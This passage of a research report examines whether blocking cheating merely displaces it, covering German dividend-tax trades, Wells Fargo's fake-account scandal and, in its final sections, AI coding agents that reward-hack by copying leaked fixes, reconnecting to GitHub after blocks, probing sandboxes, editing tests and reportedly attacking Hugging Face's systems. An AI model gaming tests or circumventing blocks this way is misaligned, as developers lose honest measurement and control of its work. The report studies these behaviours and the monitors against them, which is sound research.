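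Anyone who fails the test loses three-fifths of the credit. In the cum-cum example, the bank would still receive €750,000 in cash but a credit of only €100,000, so it would have paid €900,000 for a dividend worth €850,000 to it. The bank could offer the foreign owner less, but he already gets €850,000 by keeping the shares.

The bank can still qualify for the full credit by holding the shares long enough and taking the risk. But if the shares, worth €19 million, fall by 10 percent, the bank loses at least €1.3 million on a trade it hoped would earn €70,000. The rule doesn't need to list every kind of loan or hedge that banks might use, because the trade is attractive only if the bank can avoid most of the risk.

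Excess lending in Germany fell to about zero after the rule took effect. FOW's *German sec lending revenues plummet in 2016* (2016) reports that revenue from lending German shares fell 62 percent that year, mainly because dividend trades had disappeared. Lending can also rise around dividend dates for reasons other than tax. In the UK, which has no withholding tax on dividends, it rose mostly because some companies let shareholders take discounted new shares instead of cash. But a tax rule wouldn't have stopped that kind of trade, so the fall in Germany suggests that tax had been the main motive there.

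The rule may not have caused all of the decline. Banks had already learned from the tax court's decision of August 2015 and a series of audits that the trades could be illegal. Lending around dividend dates also declined in European countries that had not changed their rules. Casi and colleagues suggest that investors had become afraid of penalties, or that the German reform had spillover effects because the country's market is so large. Either way, the decline in those countries is evidence against one form of displacement, because lending there should have risen if traders had moved from German shares to theirs.

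Denmark provides better evidence on whether traders found a different route. It stopped paying refunds in August 2015 after discovering large-scale abuse, and resumed in 2016 with stricter checks on who was entitled to them. Excess lending of about 4 percent of publicly traded shares disappeared there but continued in Finland, Norway and Sweden. Denmark's average yearly revenue from the tax, after refunds, rose from $1.16 billion in 2010–2014 to $2.5 billion in 2015–2019. Abuse by any route lowers revenue, even if it leaves no trace in lending data, so revenue could hardly have doubled if most of the abuse had just moved to another route. Casi and colleagues had no such figures for Germany.

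### The tax difference that remains

Foreign and German shareholders still pay different taxes on the same dividend, so they can still gain from trading. The upper house of parliament warned in July 2016 that the new rule left room for avoidance. In August 2025, the finance ministry's academic advisory board made a similar criticism and proposed taxing foreign investors on payments that take the place of a dividend. At a 15 percent rate, the foreign owner in the example would keep €765,000 of his €900,000 fee, so he would do better to hold on to the shares.

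Taxing only lending fees would leave an obvious loophole. The owner could sell the shares to the bank before the dividend and buy them back afterward at an agreed lower price, making the same €900,000 as a gain on the sale. The advisory board's proposal therefore covers sale proceeds too, but the ministry thinks taxing these could conflict with Germany's tax treaties. The ministry also maintains that the 2016 rule works, based partly on its own 2023 interim evaluation, although it found that proving who bears the risk creates a lot of paperwork.

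The lending data support the ministry, but they end in 2019 and may not capture trades made through sales or derivatives. Casi and colleagues themselves expect investors to look for new ways to avoid the tax.

### Losses, investigations and recoveries

Germany's exact losses are unknown. Spengel (2023), in *Der unendliche Cum/Ex- et al. Steuerskandal*, gives €7.2 billion as the absolute minimum for cum-ex from 2005 to 2011. For cum-cum, he estimates €28.5 billion from 2000 to 2020, assuming that half of the dividends going to foreign shareholders of the largest companies passed through such trades. If 15 percent of all dividends did instead, the estimate is about €22 billion. Neither cum-cum estimate accounts for legal restrictions such as the 2016 rule, so they aren't evidence that the trades continued after it.

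The Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, published government figures on cum-ex cases, and a Bundestag paper gives the government's figures on cum-cum cases. At the end of 2024, tax authorities had the following cases.

| | Cum-ex | Cum-cum |
|---|---|---|
| Open cases | 353 | 253 |
| Tax credits and refunds at issue in open cases | €3.7 billion | About €7.3 billion |
| Closed cases | 188 | 81 |

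The closed cum-ex cases involved €3.1 billion. By August 2026, the authorities' cum-ex repayment claims had risen to €3.57 billion, as *Cum-Ex-Rückforderungen steigen auf 3,57 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports. Criminal investigations continue, and that month prosecutors charged four former Commerzbank employees with serious tax evasion, according to n-tv's *Justiz klagt im Cum-Ex-Skandal vier Ex-Commerzbanker an* (2026).

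BaFin, the German financial regulator, surveyed banks, insurers and fund managers about cum-cum trades since 2010. The government published the results in July 2026 in Deutscher Bundestag's *Aktuelle Abfrage der Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht zu Schadensmeldungen aus Cum-Cum-Geschäften in Deutschland* (2026). BaFin found that 54 banks and 18 insurers took part in the trades. The firms put their past payments and possible future costs at €4.8 billion, which includes some non-tax costs and may count some trades twice. They had set aside €638 million for future costs.

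BaFin also asked when each firm had last done a cum-cum trade. Those dates could help show whether the trades stopped in 2016, but the government's answer doesn't include them. The government also couldn't break down the €4.8 billion by year, because firms had reported only totals.

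## Wells Fargo's sales quotas and the dismissal of staff who cheated

From 2002 to 2016, the US bank Wells Fargo trained, monitored and dismissed branch staff to stop them from faking sales, but it kept the sales targets that gave them a reason to cheat. The cheating continued on a large scale, and some staff changed their methods to get past the bank's checks. In October 2016 the bank dropped the targets. This probably removed most of the reason to open false accounts, but the best counts of such accounts end just before the change, so the effect is hard to measure.

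The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors of the bank prepared with a law firm after 100 interviews. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls such reports "in-house" rather than truly independent. The bank's report came out two weeks before a shareholder meeting at which the four directors faced opposition, so they had a reason to blame managers. The findings of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, are a useful check on the report.

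### Targets, pay and pressure

Each year the bank's branch division set targets for the number of products sold, such as checking accounts and credit cards, and it kept raising them until 2013. Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Regular reports ranked districts by sales, and some managers in Los Angeles and Arizona called their branches several times a day for the latest numbers.

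Wells Fargo also based its targets on earlier sales, including bad ones. Suppose a branch can make 800 genuine sales a year and adds 200 false ones to reach a target of 1,000. If the next target is 5 percent higher, the branch needs 250 false ones.

Bankers earned only small bonuses for sales. In early 2012, about nine qualifying sales a day earned a banker $250 for the quarter, and 13 a day earned $800. Going from nine to 13 took some 250 extra sales a quarter, so the additional $550 came to little more than $2 per sale. This fits the directors' conclusion that staff cheated mainly because of pressure, and less for the bonus. Many believed they could lose their jobs for missing their targets. The directors confirmed that this sometimes happened but couldn't establish how often.

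### How staff faked sales

| Practice | What staff did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized accounts | Opened accounts or issued cards without the customer's consent | More sales |
| Simulated funding | Moved a customer's money, or their own, into a new account | The account looked genuine and counted toward targets |
| Bundling | Told customers that a product came only in a package | More sales per customer |
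| Pinning | Enrolled customers in online banking without consent | More sales |
| Sandbagging | Held back accounts that customers had requested until the next sales period | A head start on the next target |
| False contact details | Changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses | The bank couldn't reach customers who might complain |

Some staff used their own families. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

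The consultancy PwC later identified about 1.9 million potentially unauthorized accounts from January 2013 to September 2016. Some were probably authorized, but PwC didn't try to count bundling, pinning or sandbagging. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) concludes that the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Fourteen years of training and dismissals

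In 2002, investigators found that almost all the staff at a Colorado branch had been faking sales or referrals. The bank's insurance against staff dishonesty normally required it to dismiss everyone involved. It dismissed some and got an exception for the rest, because otherwise the branch would have lost most of its tellers and bankers. That year, a task force decided to teach staff the rules and then enforce them strictly.

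By 2004 the bank expected 680 cases a year, up from 63 in 2000. In a memo that August, an internal investigator wrote that staff felt they couldn't meet their targets without cheating, and recommended reducing or removing the targets. The investigator also noted that two similar banks had dismissed far fewer people after revising theirs. The task force left this out when it reported to Carrie Tolstedt, the head of regional banking, that December.

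Instead, the bank added more training and checks. It dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016, roughly 1 percent of its branch division each year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the 1 percent figure to mean that the other 99 percent were behaving properly.

The chance of getting caught was low. In 2014, the team that screened accusations received 10,964 that weren't serious enough to go straight to investigators, and it sent investigators only 693 of them. It often closed a case or recommended training without contacting any customers. When it did contact them, it spoke to at most five and usually needed three to confirm the misconduct.

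The bank also used software to look for simulated funding, but paused it from December 2013 to July 2014, partly because executives worried about the number of dismissals. After the pause, the software flagged only the most extreme 0.01 percent of employees, or about four a month. In April 2015 the bank raised this to 0.05 percent, or about 18 a month. The OCC estimates that from 2013 to 2016 this monitoring caught around 700 people, who had opened about 24,500 accounts with simulated funding. PwC found about a million such accounts, roughly 40 times as many.

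Honest staff who missed their targets were much easier to find than those who cheated. In a 2012 letter quoted in the OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, an employee told executives that "the termination ax is suspended over our head one way or another". The dismissals made cheating somewhat riskier, but the targets also made honest work riskier, which is like lowering honest pay in the model at the start.

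### Whether cheating fell

The directors' figures show misconduct rising for years and then declining after 2013.

| Measure | Early figure | Worst point | Last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations per quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
| Dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |
| Share of new checking and savings accounts with money in them | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) | Over 95% (2016) |

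Part of the early rise in allegations came from growth in the workforce, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled.

The OCC wasn't convinced that misconduct fell after 2013. Customer complaints about misconduct rose from 2014 until at least the third quarter of 2015, and by mid-2016 the screening team had 39 percent more cases than a year earlier. According to the directors' figures, the bank dismissed 483 employees in the first five months of 2016, a yearly rate of about 1,160, compared with 960 in 2015. Some of this increase may reflect greater awareness after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015. Similarly, the pause in monitoring may explain some of the earlier decline.

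The data on account funding are more informative, because they don't depend on how many people complained or how hard investigators looked. The number of accounts with signs of simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, while the share of accounts with money in them rose. So staff were probably opening fewer empty accounts, unless they had found ways to move money that PwC's method missed.

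This still doesn't show that the dismissals worked, because the bank also lowered its targets slightly for 2013 and again for 2014. It made other changes at the same time, and newspaper coverage made managers more careful. In any case, fourteen years of enforcement didn't end the cheating.

### Whether it changed form

Some staff worked around two of the bank's checks. When the bank required a deposit, at one point $100, before a new account counted as a sale, some staff themselves moved money into the accounts. When it surveyed customers by phone, some staff entered false numbers. One branch manager and her employees deleted at least 192 phone numbers to avoid the surveys.

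These tricks mostly helped hide false accounts or poor service, so they added to the old misconduct instead of replacing it. A banker who opened an unauthorized account now also had to move money without permission and perhaps change a phone number. The checks made cheating more work, which may have discouraged some staff, but each false account could now involve two or three violations.

It is harder to tell how common this was. In May 2015, managers told a board committee about 230 people dismissed after an investigation that began in Los Angeles. They said 70 percent of the cases involved phone numbers and 30 percent simulated funding. But the bank had searched specifically for these two practices, so the figures are weak evidence of the overall mix. Investigators in 2013 also thought simulated funding was new, but PwC's data show that it had already peaked in early 2012.

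The case gives good evidence that staff adapted to particular checks. But the published figures don't count each practice by year, so we can't tell from them whether staff turned to bundling or sandbagging as the bank cracked down on unauthorized accounts, or estimate the displacement share.

### Brokers who move to another regulator

Dismissing people can also move misconduct to another employer. Within Wells Fargo, bad habits spread when staff changed branches. One East Coast manager said they had learned to bundle products while working on the West Coast. The directors didn't trace where the 5,300 dismissed employees went.

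Research on stockbrokers gives a better idea of what can happen. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers, while the states oversee insurance agents. Many people are registered as both, and the work overlaps. For example, insurance agents can sell indexed annuities, retirement products whose payments depend on a basket of securities.

*Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) combined records on more than a million brokers, over two million insurance agents and about 400,000 investment advisers. Of 456,906 people who gave up their FINRA registration between 2012 and 2022 and stayed out, 26.5 percent were still registered with another financial regulator. Serious misconduct made brokers with no other registration 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points more likely to leave FINRA's system within a year. For those who were also insurance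 agents, the increase was almost 36 points.

FINRA caused some brokers to leave. In 2018 it proposed requiring firms to get its approval before hiring brokers with a substantial record of misconduct, and the next year it proposed restrictions on firms that employed unusually many of them. Honigsberg and colleagues compared the brokers targeted by these proposals with similar brokers at the same firm and in the same county, some of whom also had records of misconduct but fell outside FINRA's definition. The targeted brokers became significantly more likely to leave, and almost all of the effect came from those who were also insurance agents. Of the targeted brokers who left, 98 percent were still registered to sell insurance.

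That figure counts people rather than misconduct, so it doesn't show that the displacement share was 0.98. Suppose 100 brokers commit 20 offenses a year as brokers and five as insurance agents, and after leaving FINRA's system they commit 12 a year in insurance. Brokerage offenses fall by 20 and insurance offenses rise by seven, so the share is 0.35, even if all 100 stay in finance. Many of the people counted in the figure were also only keeping a license they already had.

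Still, some of the misconduct probably moved into insurance with the brokers. Among former brokers working in insurance, 92 percent had licenses to sell annuities and fewer than 15 percent could sell products such as home insurance, so most hadn't switched to simpler, safer work. Those with a record of misconduct continued to have more of it than others. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022) had already found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* that people who change regulators after misconduct are significantly more likely to offend again. Brokers were also more likely to move to insurance in states with lenient insurance regulators, who may miss more of their misconduct.

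The brokers could still earn money by selling investments after they moved. A dismissed Wells Fargo banker might have behaved honestly in a job without extreme targets, but the banker's replacement faced the same pressure. Removing offenders therefore works best when the cause is the person rather than the job's targets, which caused much of the cheating at Wells Fargo.

### After the targets ended

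In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into as many as 2.1 million unauthorized accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Five days after the settlement became public, the bank announced that it would end its sales targets, which it did on October 1. A new pay plan raised base salaries and tied bonuses to customer service and keeping customers.

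Without sales targets, branch staff had little to gain from most of the practices in the table, or from similar ones that the bank hadn't discovered.

Wells Fargo reported that customers opened 44 percent fewer checking accounts in October 2016 than a year earlier and applied for half as many credit cards. The decline reflects fewer false accounts, less pressure on customers to open genuine ones, and business lost because of the scandal, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

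There is no comparable count of false accounts before and after the change, because PwC's estimates stop on September 30, 2016, and the directors' figures on allegations stop six months earlier. Stumpf later agreed under oath that the bank had a systemic problem until it eliminated the targets. But he resigned less than two weeks after the targets ended, so he had little opportunity to see what happened next.

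Many later revelations concerned older conduct. In August 2017 the bank raised its estimate of potentially unauthorized accounts to about 3.5 million, after extending its review back to 2009. In November 2016 the insurer Prudential told the bank about a customer who said he had never agreed to a policy sold through its referral program. He learned of the policy only from a cancellation notice, so the sale may well have happened while referrals still counted toward targets.

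Other problems continued after 2016. In 2021 the OCC fined the bank $250 million over failings in its lending business, which its new chief executive attributed to "longstanding deficiencies", according to Banking Exchange. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, and some of that misconduct had lasted from 2011 to 2022. Reuters' *US OCC Finds "Deficiencies" In Wells Fargo's Anti-Money Laundering Controls* reports that the OCC later found weak controls against money laundering. These findings suggest that the bank was badly run in several ways, but they don't describe branch staff turning to new kinds of cheating because the sales targets had gone.

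In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. The OCC ended its 2016 order on sales practices in February 2024, and the Federal Reserve lifted its cap in June 2025. Both decisions show that regulators were satisfied with the bank's systems, but they are only indirect evidence of how often staff still cheated.

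In January 2025, the OCC (2025) announced its last decisions against former executives. It fined Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch division's former risk officer, $10 million and barred her from banking, partly because she failed to challenge the sales targets. Eight other executives had already paid a total of about $43.2 million.

### What one bank can show

Even if false accounts had disappeared in October 2016, it would be hard to say why. Wells Fargo had just replaced the head of the branch division, and the scandal was national news. The bank also began emailing customers when staff opened accounts in their names, required written consent before credit checks, and planned at least 15,000 inspection visits a year. Any of these could have reduced cheating without a change in targets.

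In 2016, Tolstedt agreed to try removing second checking accounts from bonus plans, but the bank abolished all sales targets before the trial began. Running the trial in some regions first could have given clearer evidence, because the bank could have compared those regions with the others.

A better comparison is the bank's January sales campaigns, when branches had higher daily targets but largely the same staff and rules. Every year from 2008 on, the share of new accounts with money in them was lower in January than in the average month. Many managers blamed the campaign for bad sales, so the higher targets probably explain at least part of the drop. Customers may also have less money to deposit after the holidays, and an empty account isn't necessarily a false one.

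Dropping a target also has costs, as the bank's executives knew well. According to the OCC, the targets and pressure produced more legitimate sales than the bank could otherwise have made. Tolstedt was reportedly "scared to death" that ending the January campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. False accounts added little to the bank's favorite measure, the number of products per household. Removing every account and credit card that PwC had flagged would have lowered it by at most 0.04, from about 6. So most of the sales that executives feared losing were ones PwC hadn't flagged, though they included many accounts that customers had agreed to but didn't need.

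Staff can game the new pay plan too. Under the old one, some replaced customers' email addresses with their own so that unhappy customers wouldn't receive a survey. Bonuses for customer service give staff the same reason to do this, so the bank still has to check that its surveys reach customers.

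## Blocking the ways coding agents find leaked answers

AI developers train coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests, and an agent can pass by finding a published answer instead of working out its own. Like Wells Fargo, developers have often tried to stop the cheating while keeping the measure that rewards it. Blocking the routes to leaked answers has usually cut successful cheating substantially. But agents often keep looking, and during training some have found routes that developers hadn't blocked.

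### How a past bug becomes a training task

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model reads a task, looks through files, edits code and tries it out, often over dozens of steps.

To train an agent, developers need many tasks that a computer can grade. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), of the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describe a common method in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*. They start with a bug that programmers have already fixed in a project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They restore a copy of the project to its state before the fix and give it to the agent with a description of the bug. When the agent finishes, a program runs tests that fail on the old code and pass with the programmers' fix. The agent earns the reward if its version passes them too.

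The fix, however, is already public. Programmers record their changes with Git, which saves snapshots of a project. Developers usually build a task by copying the whole project, including its history, and going back to an old snapshot. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, going back doesn't delete the later snapshots, so the fix may still be in the agent's copy. It is also on GitHub, and sometimes in a finished version of the project elsewhere on the same machine.

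The tests check only the final code, so a copied fix gets the same reward as an original one. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard bug. Seven honest attempts fail, and in the eighth the agent comes across the fix and copies it. Training then makes everything the agent did in the eighth attempt more likely, including the search that turned up the fix.

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one early training run, on tasks that involved adding features to software, the agent used leaked code in 12 percent of all attempts but in 43 percent of those that earned a reward. An attempt with leaked code was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one without. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent used leaked code afterward.

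### New routes during the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next

Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that Alibaba released in early 2026, is a clear example of an agent finding new routes to leaked answers after a patch. Cao and colleagues knew from earlier reports that agents could look up later snapshots of a project, so they removed the project's link to its online copy and the labels in its history that could lead an agent to the fix.

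Later in training, the agent began trying to get the history back by reconnecting its copy to GitHub or downloading the project again by other means. These routes led to the same fix as the route the developers had closed, so the agent had switched to a close substitute.

Cutting off the internet would have blocked all of these routes, but the agent needed it to install software and read documentation. The developers instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and the name of a network access tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. Based on manual inspection, Cao and colleagues report that this "effectively eliminated" the cheating.

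The new rule was still a patch, since a copied fix would have earned the full reward. But it was broader than the first rule because it covered many ways of reaching the online copy, including some the agent hadn't tried. It depended on how the agent worded a command, so a request that reached the fix without naming the repository would have got through, much as cum-ex traders got around Germany's 2007 rule by using a foreign bank.

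Someone who manually inspects the full record of an attempt can see where the agent got its code, and may notice a trick that no automatic filter is designed to catch. But Cao and colleagues don't say how many attempts they read or how they chose them. If they read 100 at random and found no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, since a rate of 3 percent would produce a clean sample about one time in 20. Over 100,000 attempts, that would be 3,000 cases of cheating, and training would reinforce the successful ones. The timing of the inspection also matters, because the earlier tricks appeared only late in training.

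With the rule in place, the average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130 during training, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to work on longer tasks. Attempts should get longer when an agent has to solve bugs itself, but a long search for a leaked fix would also add steps. The developers probably stopped most of the cheating they knew about. Their report doesn't include the counts of each kind of cheating before and after the rule that would be needed to estimate the share of cheating that shifted to other exploits.

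### A later count from the same laboratory

In June 2026 the Qwen team published such counts for another model, Qwen-Turbo. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier precautions, removing later history and switching off the network for tasks that didn't need it, and calls them "insufficient on their own". This suggests that the team no longer considered the problem solved, though the paper doesn't list the rule that blocked repository links among these precautions and so doesn't directly judge it.

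They reviewed Qwen-Turbo's attempts for seven kinds of suspicious behavior and compared how often each kind passed the tests.

| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tailored its code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Based its code on how it expected the grading to work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
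| Changed the testing setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looked online for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changed the tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The agent still searched the project's history in a fifth of attempts, although this no longer seemed to help. It retrieved the fix much less often, and that was the only behavior with a clear advantage. The comparison is rough because an agent may use these methods mostly on hard bugs, where it would have failed more often anyway.

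The team then added a monitor to training. It checked each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns and reduced the reward for any match. An AI reviewer regularly read new attempts, and the team added any recurring tricks to the list. The results below are averages over three sets of test problems.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 37.8% | 1.3% |
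| Matched a pattern and passed | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a match | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The drop is large, but it was measured with the same monitor used to penalize cheating in training. If the model had learned a trick that wasn't on the list, passes that used it would be counted as honest in the last row. Passes with a match fell by 28 percentage points, and passes without one rose by 20. Assuming that honest passes didn't fall, the displacement share among passing attempts is at most about 0.7, which would require the entire rise to be undetected cheating. The true share is probably much lower, because an agent that can't copy a fix will often write one itself.

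Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" because tests capture only part of what developers want, and as a model improves, it finds more ways to pass them without doing the work. They conclude that the checks must keep improving along with the model. Their training run without the monitor supports this, since late in training the pass rate could stay high while honest passes fell sharply. But the run with the monitor suggests that a developer who keeps adding patches can limit at least the recognizable kinds of cheating.

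### Switching off the network

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, directly tests a single block, cutting off internet access. The researchers gave three models the same 300 tasks three times each, with and without internet access, after removing later history from the agents' copies of the code. The same three models judged by majority vote whether an agent had tried to obtain an existing solution and whether it had found something that helped, so each model helped to assess its own attempts.

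| Model | Tried, network on | Tried, network off | Succeeded, network on | Succeeded, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7% | 58.7% | 43.8% | 25.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 84.7% | 83.3% | 71.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 90.1% | 91.0% | 79.2% | 34.0% |

The block hardly affected how often agents tried but greatly reduced how often they succeeded. Most of the remaining successes probably came from memory. The models may have seen the projects' later code in their original training, and Ludwig and colleagues count rebuilding a fix from memory as an exploit.

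These figures give an upper bound on displacement. If every success with the network on depended on the network, and every success without it was a replacement, the displacement share would be 0.58 (25.2 ÷ 43.8) for DeepSeek's model, 0.34 for GLM and 0.43 for Qwen. The true shares are lower if agents were already using their memory while the network was on.

On a second set of 113 longer tasks, successful exploits disappeared for GLM and Qwen when the network was off. For DeepSeek's model, they rose from 17.4 to 24.0 percent of attempts, but the share of attempts that passed with an exploit's help stayed at 7.7 percent. Errors by the judges may explain part of the rise. Their verdicts on success matched those of human reviewers in 82 percent of the cases checked.

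The agents often copied fixes they could have written themselves. On the first set of tasks, GLM's passes that relied on an exploit fell by 45 percentage points when the network was off, but its overall pass rate fell by only 13 points. GLM made up for most of the lost passes without using an exploit that the judges could detect.

Ludwig and colleagues tested finished models, which had no chance to adapt from one task to the next, so their results don't show what agents would learn if the block stayed in place during training.

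### Searching where there is nothing to find

Gui went further in November 2026 and tried to remove every leaked answer the agents could find. He tested nine models on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts per task. He blocked the network, deleted all later history and removed extra copies of the source code. The agents could read files and propose a fix but couldn't change anything.

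Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Gui sorts the searches into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the agent looks for later versions in the project's history or online. At the second, it searches Git's internal storage for deleted snapshots. At the highest, it searches the rest of the machine for a newer copy or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. Agents typically began with honest work, started searching when they got stuck, and widened the search as each route failed.

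In one attempt to fix a timing bug in Linux, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in its copy of the code. It searched the machine for other source code, then searched the project's history, its deleted snapshots and the network, and finally the machine again. It found nothing and settled on its own plan. In another attempt, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it checked whether the network was off, looked for later versions in its copy, and then worked out a fix from the code.

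The sandbox blocked every one of these attempts, so the agents obtained no leaked answers. But when one route was blocked, they tried another. Both results matter to a developer, because an agent that keeps searching will find the answer as soon as someone overlooks a leak.

The study probably overstates how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke it. He also classified attempts partly by which files the agent opened, and an honest engineer may open some of the same ones. For example, on a task about a build failure, every model looked through the installed software, which Gui himself considers ordinary engineering. That was the only search he recorded for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so that model is close to an exception. His tables show whether a behavior appeared in any of the three attempts, not how often, and he didn't test any of OpenAI's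 models.

Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut that models learned in training environments that leaked answers. Qwen-Turbo's history searches fit this view, since they continued after they had stopped working. But an agent without this habit could also have reason to search, because it can't know in advance that an environment is clean, and a search that takes two steps out of a hundred can be worth trying even if it rarely works. Ludwig and colleagues found that agents mostly stopped when told to solve the task independently, so the habit, if it is one, is easy to interrupt. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to train similar models with and without leaks and then test both in a clean environment.

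### Harder tasks and blocked routes

No model searched for the answer on two of Gui's tasks, which were to correct an email address in a copyright notice and to add a label to an image format. Both were among the tasks whose results varied least between attempts. Gui treats tasks with more variable results as harder, and more models tended to search on those.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested the effect of difficulty more directly on 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. One task was to find certain records in a large log file. An honest solution took about eight steps, but OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two steps. Thaman also made harder versions of such tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. These changes lengthened the typical honest solution from 12 steps to 23.

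Cheating increased for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent of attempts, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8 percent. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be meaningful by itself, but the pattern across models is hard to explain by chance. It also fits the model at the start of this report, in which an exploit becomes more attractive when honest work earns less reward for the same effort.

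Thaman then made the tasks harder to exploit, for instance by restricting which files agents could read and protecting the grading code. Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of attempts, while the share of tasks that agents solved barely changed. When o3 could no longer reach the file with the answers, it solved the task honestly. The count covers six kinds of cheating and would have included any switch among them, so the drop is good evidence that the changes suppressed cheating. However, Thaman notes that his detection rules could miss new tricks, and the models had no further training in which to learn any.

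He also tried the measures separately. Protecting the grading reduced cheating by about 42 percent and restricting file access by about 37 percent, compared with 88 percent for all the measures together. Agents may have switched methods when only one measure was in place, or each measure may have stopped different exploits.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) concludes that agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating. He also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on harder tasks in early 2026, as Thaman did. On an early version of one METR benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts, sometimes by elaborate methods. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks,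 apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

Rogero's examples of escalation come from different models and companies, so putting them in order of severity doesn't show that blocking one exploit led to the next. The dates of the fines for interest-rate and currency rigging can mislead in the same way. Gui's records and the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next are better evidence. Gui's records show single agents trying one route after another, and in Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, new routes appeared after the developers had closed the old one.

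### Whether more capable models cheat more

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On a benchmark of impossible tasks, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested on them.

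Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SpecBench*. They asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a simple file reader to an operating system. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers treat the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking, and it was smaller for more capable models. The gap grew with program size, by about 27 percentage points in the worst cases for every tenfold increase in code.

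This measure doesn't separate cheating from poor work. One agent cheated openly by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and makes mistakes when combining its features also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so the difference between visible and hidden test scores could shrink even if they cheated just as often. The result therefore doesn't contradict studies that count searches for leaked answers.

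How often a model copies leaked answers can depend as much on its environment as on the model itself. According to Rogero, Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a public set of coding problems in June 2026. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known fix in 63 percent of the successful attempts. Gui found that the same model almost never searched for answers in his sealed environment, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. The two results can both be right because the tasks and tools differed, but Cursor's casts doubt on his conclusion. A developer who tests a model only in environments without leaked answers may underestimate how often it will copy them when they are available.

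## Penalizing exploits or changing what training teaches

Besides blocking leaked answers, AI developers can instruct a model not to cheat, penalize the cheating they detect, or change what the model learns from it. Instructions often reduce cheating without ending it. In small experiments, penalties have worked better when the detector missed little cheating and the model could earn rewards honestly. A model that learns to cheat on one task can also start misbehaving in other ways. A method called inoculation prompting seems to limit that spread, even when it doesn't stop the cheating.

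### Telling models not to cheat

In 2025, METR tried several instructions on an AI agent that often cheated. Rogero reprints the results.

| Added instruction | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of these wordings helped much, and asking for the intended method may have backfired. But if METR made, say, 20 attempts with each wording, the difference between 80 and 70 percent would be only two attempts.

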